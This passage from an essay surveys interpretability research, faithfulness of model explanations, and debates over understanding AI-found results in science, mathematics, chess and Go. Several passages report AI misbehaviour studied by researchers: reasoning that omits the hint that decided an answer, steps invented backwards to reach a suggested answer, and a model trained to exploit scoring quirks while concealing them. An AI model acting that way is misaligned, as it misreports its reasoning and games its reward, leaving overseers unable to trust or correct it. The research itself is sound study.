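Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is the amount of that feature in the current input. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce x as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the amounts at zero. They then label a feature by reading examples of text in which it is active, or have another AI model do this. Amodei mentions one feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. When Anthropic's researchers raised the amount of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

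Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of them.

### Tracing one answer

A list of features doesn't explain an answer any more than a list of parts explains an engine. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, wanted to know how features combine to produce a particular output. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, with a method whose details appear in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The method has four main steps:

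1. They train a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for many of the original model's units.
2. They run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows.
3. They add "error nodes" for whatever the replacement gets wrong. Nobody can interpret these.
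4. They delete the weak arrows and group related features by hand, until the graph is small enough to read.

The method does not explain attention, the part of the model that moves information from one word to another. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and treat them as given.

In the introductory example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas and correctly answers Austin. It might have memorised the answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then combined with features for naming a capital and led to Austin.

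That graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

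This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step about Texas. A plausible explanation made up afterwards would be unlikely to predict the new answer so exactly. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look, because the researchers' method of intervening guarantees that certain early effects will match the graph. The researchers acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

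The two-step account is incomplete because the graph also contains arrows that run directly from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore combined real inference with something like a memorised association. Lindsey and colleagues found similar parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied.

Their work on addition shows why it isn't enough to ask the model how it got an answer. The model correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. One route inside the model estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another handles only the last digits, and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest such number to 92 is 95.

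When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. They found no sign of this procedure in the graph, so although the answer would convince a teacher, it wasn't a faithful explanation. They think the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating people's descriptions, and learned to do arithmetic separately, through the gradual adjustment of its weights.

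The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In one case, the model had to predict the year of publication in a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, and it predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model uses some of the same machinery to date citations and do arithmetic, which would be hard to discover from its outputs alone.

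In one of the researchers' medical examples, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain under her right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The researchers asked the model which one other symptom to check for, and it suggested disturbed vision. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt never named. Pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by blood pressure. The graph also contained weaker signs of a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis.

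An explanation like that could help a doctor see which diagnosis lay behind the suggestion and notice if the model had ignored something. But Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case, and another of their cases was much less clear. In it, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph contained features for a heart attack and similar emergencies, but his symptoms contributed little to them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another.

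### Words the model is ready to say

Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt. Gurnee and colleagues introduced a cheaper method in July 2026, mainly using the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ask which words the activations at some point in the model would, on average, make it more likely to say, either immediately or later. Apart from some rescaling, the calculation is

scores = W × J × h

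Here h is the list of activations at the chosen point. J is a table of how much a small change in each of those activations changes the model's final activations, averaged over a thousand prompts. W is the table the model uses to turn final activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The words with the highest scores give a rough reading of h. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table like J.

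The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the experiment on 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen substitutes. The answer changed to fit the substitute in 54% of trials on the smallest of three models and 70% on each of the other two. These rates are impressive given that each swap changed only two patterns, but at least three swaps in ten did not have the expected effect.

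Another experiment shows why reading a concept inside a model is not enough to explain its answer. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The lens showed the word "Spanish" in both cases, but the word affected only the choice of author. Someone who had looked without intervening would have wrongly given the same explanation for the continuation.

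Only about 25 of the patterns the lens picks out are active at a time, and they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Yet they seem to matter a great deal for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Gurnee and colleagues took the model's representation of an intermediate step, such as the country that a question hints at, and split it into the part the lens can express and the part it can't. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the second part, which was much larger, did so in only 28%, and in 6% when the researchers kept the swap from affecting the first part.

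Researchers may therefore be able to follow some kinds of reasoning without decoding everything in the network. But the lens has major limitations. It can show a concept directly only if the vocabulary has a single entry for it, so "prompt injection" appears as two unrelated words. It lists concepts without showing how they fit together. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some readings from later layers make no sense.

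### How much of the model's behaviour the methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published a selection of the successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In about half of the poems they examined, they found signs that the model chose its rhymes before writing a line. They couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead in the other half or their tools had missed the planning.

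These figures are for one model in 2025, and "satisfying" was the researchers' own judgment. The later, more systematic results measure how often swapping a concept has the predicted effect. A swap that works in 70% of trials doesn't show that anyone can explain 70% of the model's behaviour. Nobody has a single percentage for that, and it isn't obvious how to define one, partly because some behaviours matter more than others. If a model gets the grammar of a sentence right for reasons nobody can trace, but names the wrong drug for a reason somebody can, most people would care much more about the drug.

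Most of this evidence also comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments on Claude because they would need its weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example of the lens on an open model, which is the right sort of check.

Amodei's goal for 2027 depends on the harder task of finding a problem when nobody knows what it is. He describes an exercise in which one team built a flaw into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, although the teams knew there was something to find.

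### Several explanations for the same network

When one trace passes its tests, other traces may pass them too. For example, suppose a staircase lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is up, and a small network predicts whether it is lit. One unit computes u, the number of switches that are up, and another computes v, which is 1 if both are up and 0 otherwise. The output is u − 2v, which is 1 when exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise.

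One engineer might say that the network counts the switches that are up and subtracts 2 if both are. Another might say that it checks whether at least one switch is up, which is u − v, and then subtracts 1 if both are. Both correctly predict the network's output for every input. They also agree about what happens if someone changes u or v, because u − 2v and (u − v) − v are the same formula. They disagree only about whether the network "counts" or "checks for at least one", and no experiment on this network could settle that.

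Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, that a single part could be interpreted in several ways, and that more than one algorithm could pass the usual causal tests. Larger networks presumably have more of these competing explanations, but nobody can search them exhaustively to check. Gurnee and colleagues face a similar problem because their lens has more patterns than the model has dimensions, so there are many ways to write the same activations as a sum of patterns. They choose one by allowing only a few patterns at a time, and they admit that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary.

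How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If two explanations give the same predictions in every case, including after any change someone could make, a doctor can safely use either. It is more worrying when they agree only on the cases people have tried. In the earlier example of the cancer scans, "it looks for tumours" and "it looks for faint marks from the scanner" both fit all the hospital's data. Researchers could tell them apart by removing the marks from a scan. But somebody has to think of the second explanation first, and a convincing graph in which every label mentions tumours would make that less likely.

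People who want a justification have a different problem. A man whose loan application failed may ask whether the bank's model rejected him because of his ethnicity or his address. If the two are mixed together in the model's activations, one faithful description might mention ethnicity and another might not, and more interpretability research may not settle which one the bank should give him. He might do better to ask whether the decision would have changed if his ethnicity had been different and everything else the same, since the bank can test that without looking inside the model.

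### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This is by far the easiest kind of explanation to read, and if it accurately showed how the model reached its answer, most users would need nothing else. The example of 36 + 59 is not quite a fair test of it, because there the model explained its answer only afterwards, and reasoning written beforehand can affect what the model answers.

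Some of the model's reasoning seems to happen in the steps it writes out. Gurnee and colleagues weakened the model's unwritten reasoning by removing the strongest patterns that their lens found. The model then did much worse on school mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out the steps.

But a model can write down steps that matter and still leave out the consideration that decided the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. In most cases where a hint changed the model's choice, the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Lindsey and colleagues found a related failure by looking inside a model. Given a suggested final answer, the model worked backwards and invented an intermediate result that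 would lead to it. It wrote the steps in the usual order, so a reader would have taken them for a calculation.

Training can make such omissions more likely. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known quirks in the program that scored its answers. For example, the program gave higher scores to poems that ended with an extra verse about the poem itself. The researchers who trained the model also penalised it for mentioning these quirks, so it did not disclose them when people asked. Inside the model, a feature for the quirks was active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tried. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would start an extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

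In that case, researchers looked inside the model and found something that its written output did not show. They knew roughly what to look for, but developers who read a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour usually don't. OpenAI also reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor.

### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that for serious decisions people should build models they can read from the start, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her reasoning was that if an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it would amount to the same model, and people could throw the original away. If it didn't, it would sometimes be wrong, and users couldn't tell when.

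A scorecard is the most familiar example. An imaginary one for the doctor's ward adds 30 points if the patient takes more than 24 breaths a minute, 20 if the blood pressure is below some limit, and 18 if the patient has become confused. A patient with all three signs scores 68. The doctor can see why, and if she knows that he has been confused for years, she can take off 18 points. Rudin denied that models this clear are usually less accurate. One of her examples was a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences. It predicted whether people would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts were using.

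Rudin was writing mainly about explanations that imitate a model without examining its activations. Her argument is still strong for the data she had in mind, where each input is a named measurement. Simple models often do as well as complex ones on such data, as Peters also conceded. A hospital that wants a risk score based on a few dozen such measurements should probably try a scorecard first, and ask the vendor of any more complicated model to show that it does better on the hospital's own patients.

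The argument is much weaker for the systems most people now call AI. A single pixel or word means little by itself, and nobody has written a scorecard that can hold a conversation, read a scan as well as a radiologist or predict the shape of a protein. If people want these abilities, they will have to use models they can't read. They could still refuse to use such models for serious decisions, as Rudin recommended, but then they would have to accept mistakes that a better system would have prevented.

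Her dilemma about explanations applies only to a summary of the whole model, which has to be right about every input. An explanation of a single answer has to be right only about that answer, so it can be shorter than the model without being false. For example, a scorecard might have 200 lines, but explaining the score of a patient who met three of the conditions would take only those three lines.

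### Faithful and short enough to use

Whether research can remove opacity depends largely on whether explanations of big networks can also be both faithful and short. A complete record of the multiplications behind the 68 would be perfectly faithful but too long for any doctor to use. A sentence such as "the patient is probably bleeding" is easy to use, but it may have little to do with what the network did. Lindsey and colleagues produce explanations that fall between these two, losing some accuracy when they build the replacement model and more when they prune the graph and group the features.

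Most lines of a scorecard contribute nothing to a given patient's score, whereas nearly every part of a large network contributes a little. Imagine that researchers could divide the score of 68 exactly into 10,000 contributions, of which the largest five add up to 40 points. The doctor could read those five in a few seconds, but the other 9,995, which average less than 0.003 points each, add up to 28. She loses little by ignoring them if they have nothing in common. But if several thousand of them respond to the same thing, such as the ward the patient is on, the short list leaves out one of the main reasons for the score. Better tools could group and name those contributions, which is a large part of what researchers hope to achieve by finding features. This works only if the network's computation divides into parts that people have words for.

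Lindsey and colleagues found an example of this kind of omission in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit quirks, one of which was a liking for chocolate in recipes. The model suggested chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Most of the push towards chocolate came from routes other than the features for those quirks, including features for herbs that the training had apparently connected to chocolate directly. Suppressing the quirk features still changed the answer to vegetables, so an explanation based on those features alone would pass this test while leaving out most of the cause.

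Optimists can reply that people rarely need to know the whole cause of an answer. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* suggests that a system is intelligible enough if people can question it and hold it to account at the level that matters for its use. Müller similarly says that we ask other people for only so much justification, and ask for more when the stakes are high. For example, a doctor may only need to know whether the score took account of the drug that slows her patient's pulse. Researchers might answer this by finding the feature for the drug, suppressing it and seeing whether the score changed. The answer would be short, and faithful as far as it went. It would also help with the problem that Lange's advice left open, because the doctor would know whether she was about to count the drug twice.

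This seems right, and the experiments on Dallas and spiders suggest that researchers can already answer some questions of this form. They are much further from showing that nothing else mattered. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist. To rule out others, they would have to know what was in the error nodes, the attention patterns and the features that nobody has found. Yet people often want an explanation in order to rule something out. The hospital wants to know that its network isn't relying on marks from a scanner, and Amodei wants to know that a model has no tendency to deceive.

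So opacity can be reduced, and Müller seems too pessimistic about answering specific questions about particular answers. Müller may still be right that no one can give a complete account that a person could survey, and nothing published so far shows otherwise. Each reduction also applies to only one version of a model, because after retraining someone has to check that the old features still have the same function.

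The doctor could learn from a faithful explanation what the 68 was based on, but not whether it was correct. If it was based on falling blood pressure, she could check the blood pressure. If it was based on the ward, she might give the score less weight. If it was based on a pattern in the record that no doctor has a name for, she could not judge whether that was a good reason until somebody worked out what the pattern meant. Experiments are needed to find out whether doctors who get such explanations make better decisions.

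## Whether people can come to understand what a model has found

Suppose researchers discovered that the hospital's score of 68 came from a pattern in patients' records that no doctor had noticed. The hospital could keep using the score, and patients would probably benefit, but doctors would still not know how the pattern was related to illness or whether a drug could act on its cause. Many scientists and mathematicians think an answer without a reason is worth much less than the same answer with one. Some hope to get the reason later, and a few researchers have tried to find what a model has learned and teach it to people.

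### Intellectual debt

Programmers take on "technical debt" when they use a shortcut that somebody will have to fix later. In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, argues that people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer that nobody can yet explain. Medicine has long done this, with aspirin and lithium for example, and Zittrain accepts that it is often worthwhile. He worries more about unexplained answers accumulating and affecting one another.

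Understanding how drugs work matters because nobody could run a trial of every pair. Ten drugs make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. A pharmacologist who knows that two drugs both thin the blood can warn against combining them without a trial. If nobody knows how either drug works, doctors may learn of the danger only when a patient bleeds.

One of Zittrain's examples concerns two booksellers on Amazon. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that they were each offering a new copy of a textbook about flies for more than a million dollars. One seller's program was setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's program was setting its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of repricing therefore multiplied both prices by

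0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

A price that rises by 27% each round goes from $100 to over $23 million in 52 rounds, and the actual price passed $23 million before someone stepped in. Each of the two pricing rules made sense by itself. Eisen could work out what had happened because the rules were so simple. He might not have been able to if two trained networks had been setting the prices.

A scientist who relies on AI may not realize how much she doesn't understand. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, describe three ways this can happen in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). A scientist may think she understands something because her model predicts it well. She may believe she is considering every hypothesis when she is considering only those her AI tools can test. And she may treat the tools as neutral, although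 they reflect the choices of the people who built them and collected the data.

A hospital research team could easily fall into the second of these illusions. If its model predicts deterioration from electronic records, the team will tend to ask questions it can answer from those records, and may slowly forget that some patients get worse for reasons nobody wrote down. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists will produce more but understand less. They base this on older research about how people think and how scientific communities work, and did not measure how using AI affected scientists. Their paper is therefore more useful for identifying risks than for judging how common they are.

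### What stands in the way

Philosophers disagree about whether a model's opacity by itself prevents people from using it to learn about the world. Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that it usually doesn't. She discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counters sit on a grid and a counter moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. The grid soon divides into separate blocks, even if each counter needs only about a third of its neighbours to match. A researcher can learn from this without knowing how a programmer coded the moves. To explain a real city, though, the researcher needs evidence that its residents move for this reason.

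Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", because it leaves the link between the model and the world in doubt. She applies the same test to neural networks. The link is fairly strong for a network that detects skin cancer from photographs, because dermatologists have long known that the look of a mole is connected with cancer. It is weak for a network that sorts photographs of faces by sexual orientation, because nobody has good evidence of what connects a person's face with their orientation. The two networks are about equally opaque, so she concludes that the difference in what people can learn from them must come from the evidence.

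Florian Boge disagrees in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022). Schelling knew what everything in his model stood for because he had chosen it, but nobody chose what the quantities inside a trained network stand for. Scientists may therefore have excellent evidence that the network's predictions are true without knowing what it has learned. Boge fears that scientists will get better at predicting complicated things without understanding them any better.

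In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google described a network they had trained to tell from a photograph of the retina whether the eye belonged to a man or a woman. It scored 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5. Eye doctors had not known that these photographs contained this information. The tests left little doubt that male and female retinas differ, but the doctors still could not say how.

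Sullivan could reply that link uncertainty remained high in this case because nobody had evidence about which part of the eye mattered. That is true, but people lacked that evidence largely because they could not see what the network was responding to. Sullivan seems right about models that work with things scientists already have ideas about, and Boge about models that have found something new, which are the ones people most want to learn from.

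Both are mainly concerned with the kind of understanding that consists of having an explanation. Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* discusses another kind, which consists of skills. A radiologist who has learned to spot tumours on X-rays understands something about X-rays, even if she can't describe her method. Stuart distinguishes a skill from a mere ability. A skill takes effort to learn, applies to a particular kind of task, and is at least partly under the person's control. Sharp eyesight is a mere ability. It lets a person see more on an X-ray, but doesn't give them more understanding.

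On this account, software that warns a doctor about her patients may give her a new ability, much as better glasses would. She gains understanding if she becomes more skilled as a result. One could test this by taking the software away and checking whether she recognises patients in danger better than she did before she used it. That test would be too strict for some cases, because people can also be skilled at using a tool, as an astronomer is with a telescope. Stuart thinks that people can gain this kind of understanding by using AI as a tool or collaborator, but that no current or near-future algorithm has it.

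His account means that a person could learn from a model before anyone had put its discovery into words. Stuart cites a four-year study of ecologists who often mastered a technique before they could describe its steps. But skill will not satisfy someone who wants to know why a theorem is true.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

Mathematicians began arguing publicly about this in September 2026. Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed it. Terence Tao's signature attracted attention because, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, he had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional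 video a few months earlier.

The signatories argue roughly as follows:

1. The main goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding, and solving problems is a means to it and a sign of it.
2. The sign used to be reliable, because nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook.
3. AI companies use famous problems to measure their models, and announce solutions in a rush, without isolating the new ideas or crediting earlier work properly.
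4. So a solved problem no longer shows that anyone understands more.
5. If companies produce such results faster and faster, they may ruin the problems that students learn from, and fewer mathematicians may be willing to do the slow work of making sense of the results.

The signatories do not ask anyone to stop using AI, which they say could speed up real understanding. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared an AI solution to being dropped by air on the summit of Everest, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. Tao went further in a lecture on 9 October, saying that pursuing problem-solving alone was now "actively harmful" to the long-term health of mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

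Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not sign, although his own story supports much of the argument. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began with cubes and looked at the differences between them:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- differences of those: 12, 18, 24
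- differences again: 6, 6

He found that the last row is always constant, and that for nth powers the constant is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which is 6 for cubes. This didn't help him with Fermat, but when his teachers later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. He would have missed that understanding if someone had given him a proof.

Gowers objects to the first step. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding, but others, including him, mostly want to solve problems and value understanding as a way to do so. He does not want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong. The correction is fair, but it makes the future look less comfortable for people like him. Once a machine has solved a problem, they lose part of their reason to seek understanding, though people who want understanding for its own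 sake can still pursue it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejects more of the declaration in one of the essays in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has always changed as mathematicians adopted algebra, numerical methods and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb, and mathematicians also use theorems they have never fully understood. Nguyen thinks that having to work out in groups what an AI proof means may usefully force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding.

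Comparing AI proofs to the classification has the same weakness as using Hardwig's physicists as a precedent for the risk score, because for many AI proofs there is nobody to ask about any part. Nguyen also points out that nobody regrets losing the skills navigators once used to find their longitude, since GPS does it better. But GPS gives navigators the position they wanted to know, whereas a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true can't learn this from a message that a computer has accepted the proof.

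Nguyen's point that understanding has always been selective is much stronger, and the declaration doesn't really answer it. In the other essay, Levent Doğan of LMU Munich agrees that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He thinks it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it, and says that 25 Fields medallists could have used the occasion to call for different rewards.

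### What mathematicians have learned from AI proofs

The first reports on the Navier–Stokes proof were discouraging. James Maynard, who signed the declaration, said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the 166-page paper did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. He thought it might help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, called the paper terribly written. He was almost as unhappy with his own AI-assisted paper, which he had rushed out in response, but he said its introduction contained all the key ideas.

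In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated one without first having some of the ideas. Now an AI system can produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede therefore say that OpenAI has given an answer but perhaps not a solution.

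They are not suggesting that ideas are enough without a complete proof. In the past, mathematicians sometimes announced a grand insight with an incomplete proof, and this could also delay progress in a field, because others could neither rely on the result nor get much credit for finishing the proof. Some people will find it odd to call a problem unsolved when it has a correct proof, but the Clay Mathematics Institute did say that it wanted a proof of Navier–Stokes partly for the understanding a proof gives.

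Reactions to the Riemann proof in November were similar, although people had much less time to study it. Tao said, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, and compared the work to strip-mining. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects other views from the press. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it was outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Maynard was more hopeful and said the proof might rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it. Tao also noted that there was at least a human author to consult.

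These remarks show what experts thought within days or weeks. Mathematicians often need years to absorb a major human proof, so it would be surprising if they had learned much from 17 million lines of Lean by early December. Results from earlier in 2026 are a better guide to what can happen with more time.

In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of dots on a page can be exactly one centimetre apart. A row of 100 dots spaced one centimetre apart has 99 such pairs, and a 10-by-10 grid has 180. Mathematicians know slightly better grids for large numbers of dots, and Erdős thought that no arrangement could do much better than those. The model found one that does, using ideas from a part of number theory that few people had expected to be relevant. *The Unlit Proof* (Perera, 2026) reports that nine leading mathematicians then wrote a short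 version of the argument that people could follow.

The other case involves the Riemann hypothesis itself, before it was proved. In the summer an unreleased version of Claude tried more than 600 approaches to the hypothesis and failed, so its human operator settled for an easier goal. The hypothesis implies that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, and since 1989 mathematicians had had a proof that this holds for at least 40% of them. Claude raised the figure to 67.25%. Youness Lamzouri, an expert at the University of Lorraine, tried to read the paper but gave up after a couple of hours because it was too complicated, according to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*.

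Lamzouri then read the published articles that Claude's proof had drawn on most. He realised he could avoid much of the complicated mathematics by adding a certain condition to the equations. This gave him a far simpler proof of the same 67.25%, and he also proved things that Claude had not. Maynard said Lamzouri's argument made everything conceptually clearer for people in the field.

In November the full proof made these percentages obsolete by showing that all of those zeros are on the line. Lamzouri still has the new way of looking at the problem, which he hopes to use in related areas. But he got it mostly from articles by people, after learning from Claude's result that there was something to find and using its references to work out where to look. This may not work as well when an AI system's result is further from anything people have written.

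Both cases also concern single results that attracted a lot of attention from experts, unlike OpenAI's 722 papers from October. David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, writes in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* that a human mathematician cannot understand most of these papers, and that OpenAI has already retracted some because of mistakes. He supports Tao's proposal that mathematicians give more credit for digesting proofs, which means absorbing and simplifying them and showing how they relate to other work. PhD students might then earn their degrees partly by explaining a result that a machine found.

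People can use a theorem as a step in another argument without having read its proof, so Manderscheid goes too far when he says that they can't apply mathematics if they don't know why it works. But they do need to know why it works to adapt the method to a new problem. In his own example, MRI scans became much quicker because researchers worked out in the 2000s why a few measurements could be enough to reconstruct a whole image, and then designed scans around that insight. Knowing only that some faster scan was possible would not have let them do this.

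### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess offers the most direct test of whether people can learn something new from the inside of a model. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. Its strength might therefore come partly from ideas that no human player has had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

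The researchers began with positions in which the strongest version of AlphaZero chose a different move from a slightly weaker earlier version, presumably because it had learned something the earlier one had not. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves, so they could compare the line of play it preferred with one it rejected. They recorded the network's activations along both lines.

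They then looked for a concept, by which they meant a direction in the activations, much like the features that other researchers find in language models. If z⁺ is the list of activations on the preferred line and z⁻ the list on the rejected one, they wanted a list of weights v such that

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at each step along the two lines. The dot means that they multiplied matching numbers and added up the results. They also wanted as many of the weights as possible to be zero. Suppose, for example, that three units have activations (3, 1, 5) on the preferred line and (3, 4, 2) on the rejected one. The weights (0, 0, 1) give 5 and 2, so they pass the test. The weights (0, −1, 0) also pass, since they give −1 and −4. A single comparison therefore leaves several candidates, and many of the directions that a computer finds in this way will be accidents.

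So the researchers filtered the candidates, first by testing whether another network could learn each concept, which ruled out most of them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet play the relevant moves and trained it on a small set of positions in which the concept was prominent. They counted the concept as teachable if the network then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions with the same concept more often than it did after training on unrelated positions.

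They also filtered the concepts for novelty. They compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on human games, and calculated the main directions in which each set varied. They counted a concept as new if they could reconstruct it more accurately using the directions from AlphaZero's games than using the same number from human games. This measure is reasonable, but it shows only that a concept is rare in human games. Some player may have had the idea but seldom had a chance to use it.

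Four leading grandmasters then took part in a three-stage experiment. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions, with no explanation in words. Finally they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first, though some improved much more than others.

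This is encouraging, but four people is a very small sample. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. The individual gains are also hard to interpret, because each player saw only a few dozen positions in total. If a player has a 50% chance of solving any puzzle and tries 12 before the lesson and 12 after it, the two scores will often differ by two or three puzzles by luck alone.

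The study also did not include a comparison group of grandmasters who looked at AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just came to expect the kind of surprising move that AlphaZero tends to play. The researchers did make this comparison with the network they trained, which is some evidence that the concepts carry real information. A larger study with the same comparison for people would be fairly easy to run, since there are many strong players and bad moves are harmless.

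If the gains were real, the grandmasters acquired the kind of understanding Stuart describes, because they became better at finding moves in new positions although nobody gave them a theory of why those moves were good. Chess is unusually well suited to this kind of teaching, because the model was clearly stronger than the grandmasters and the researchers could produce as many examples as they wanted.

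### Go players after AlphaGo

The game of Go provides evidence from far more people, though not from an experiment. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In the second game it played a move that commentators first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a person choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. Players soon had similar programs on their own computers and could look up how good any move was.

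In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried in earlier games, and these new moves tended to be better than the new moves players had made before AlphaGo.

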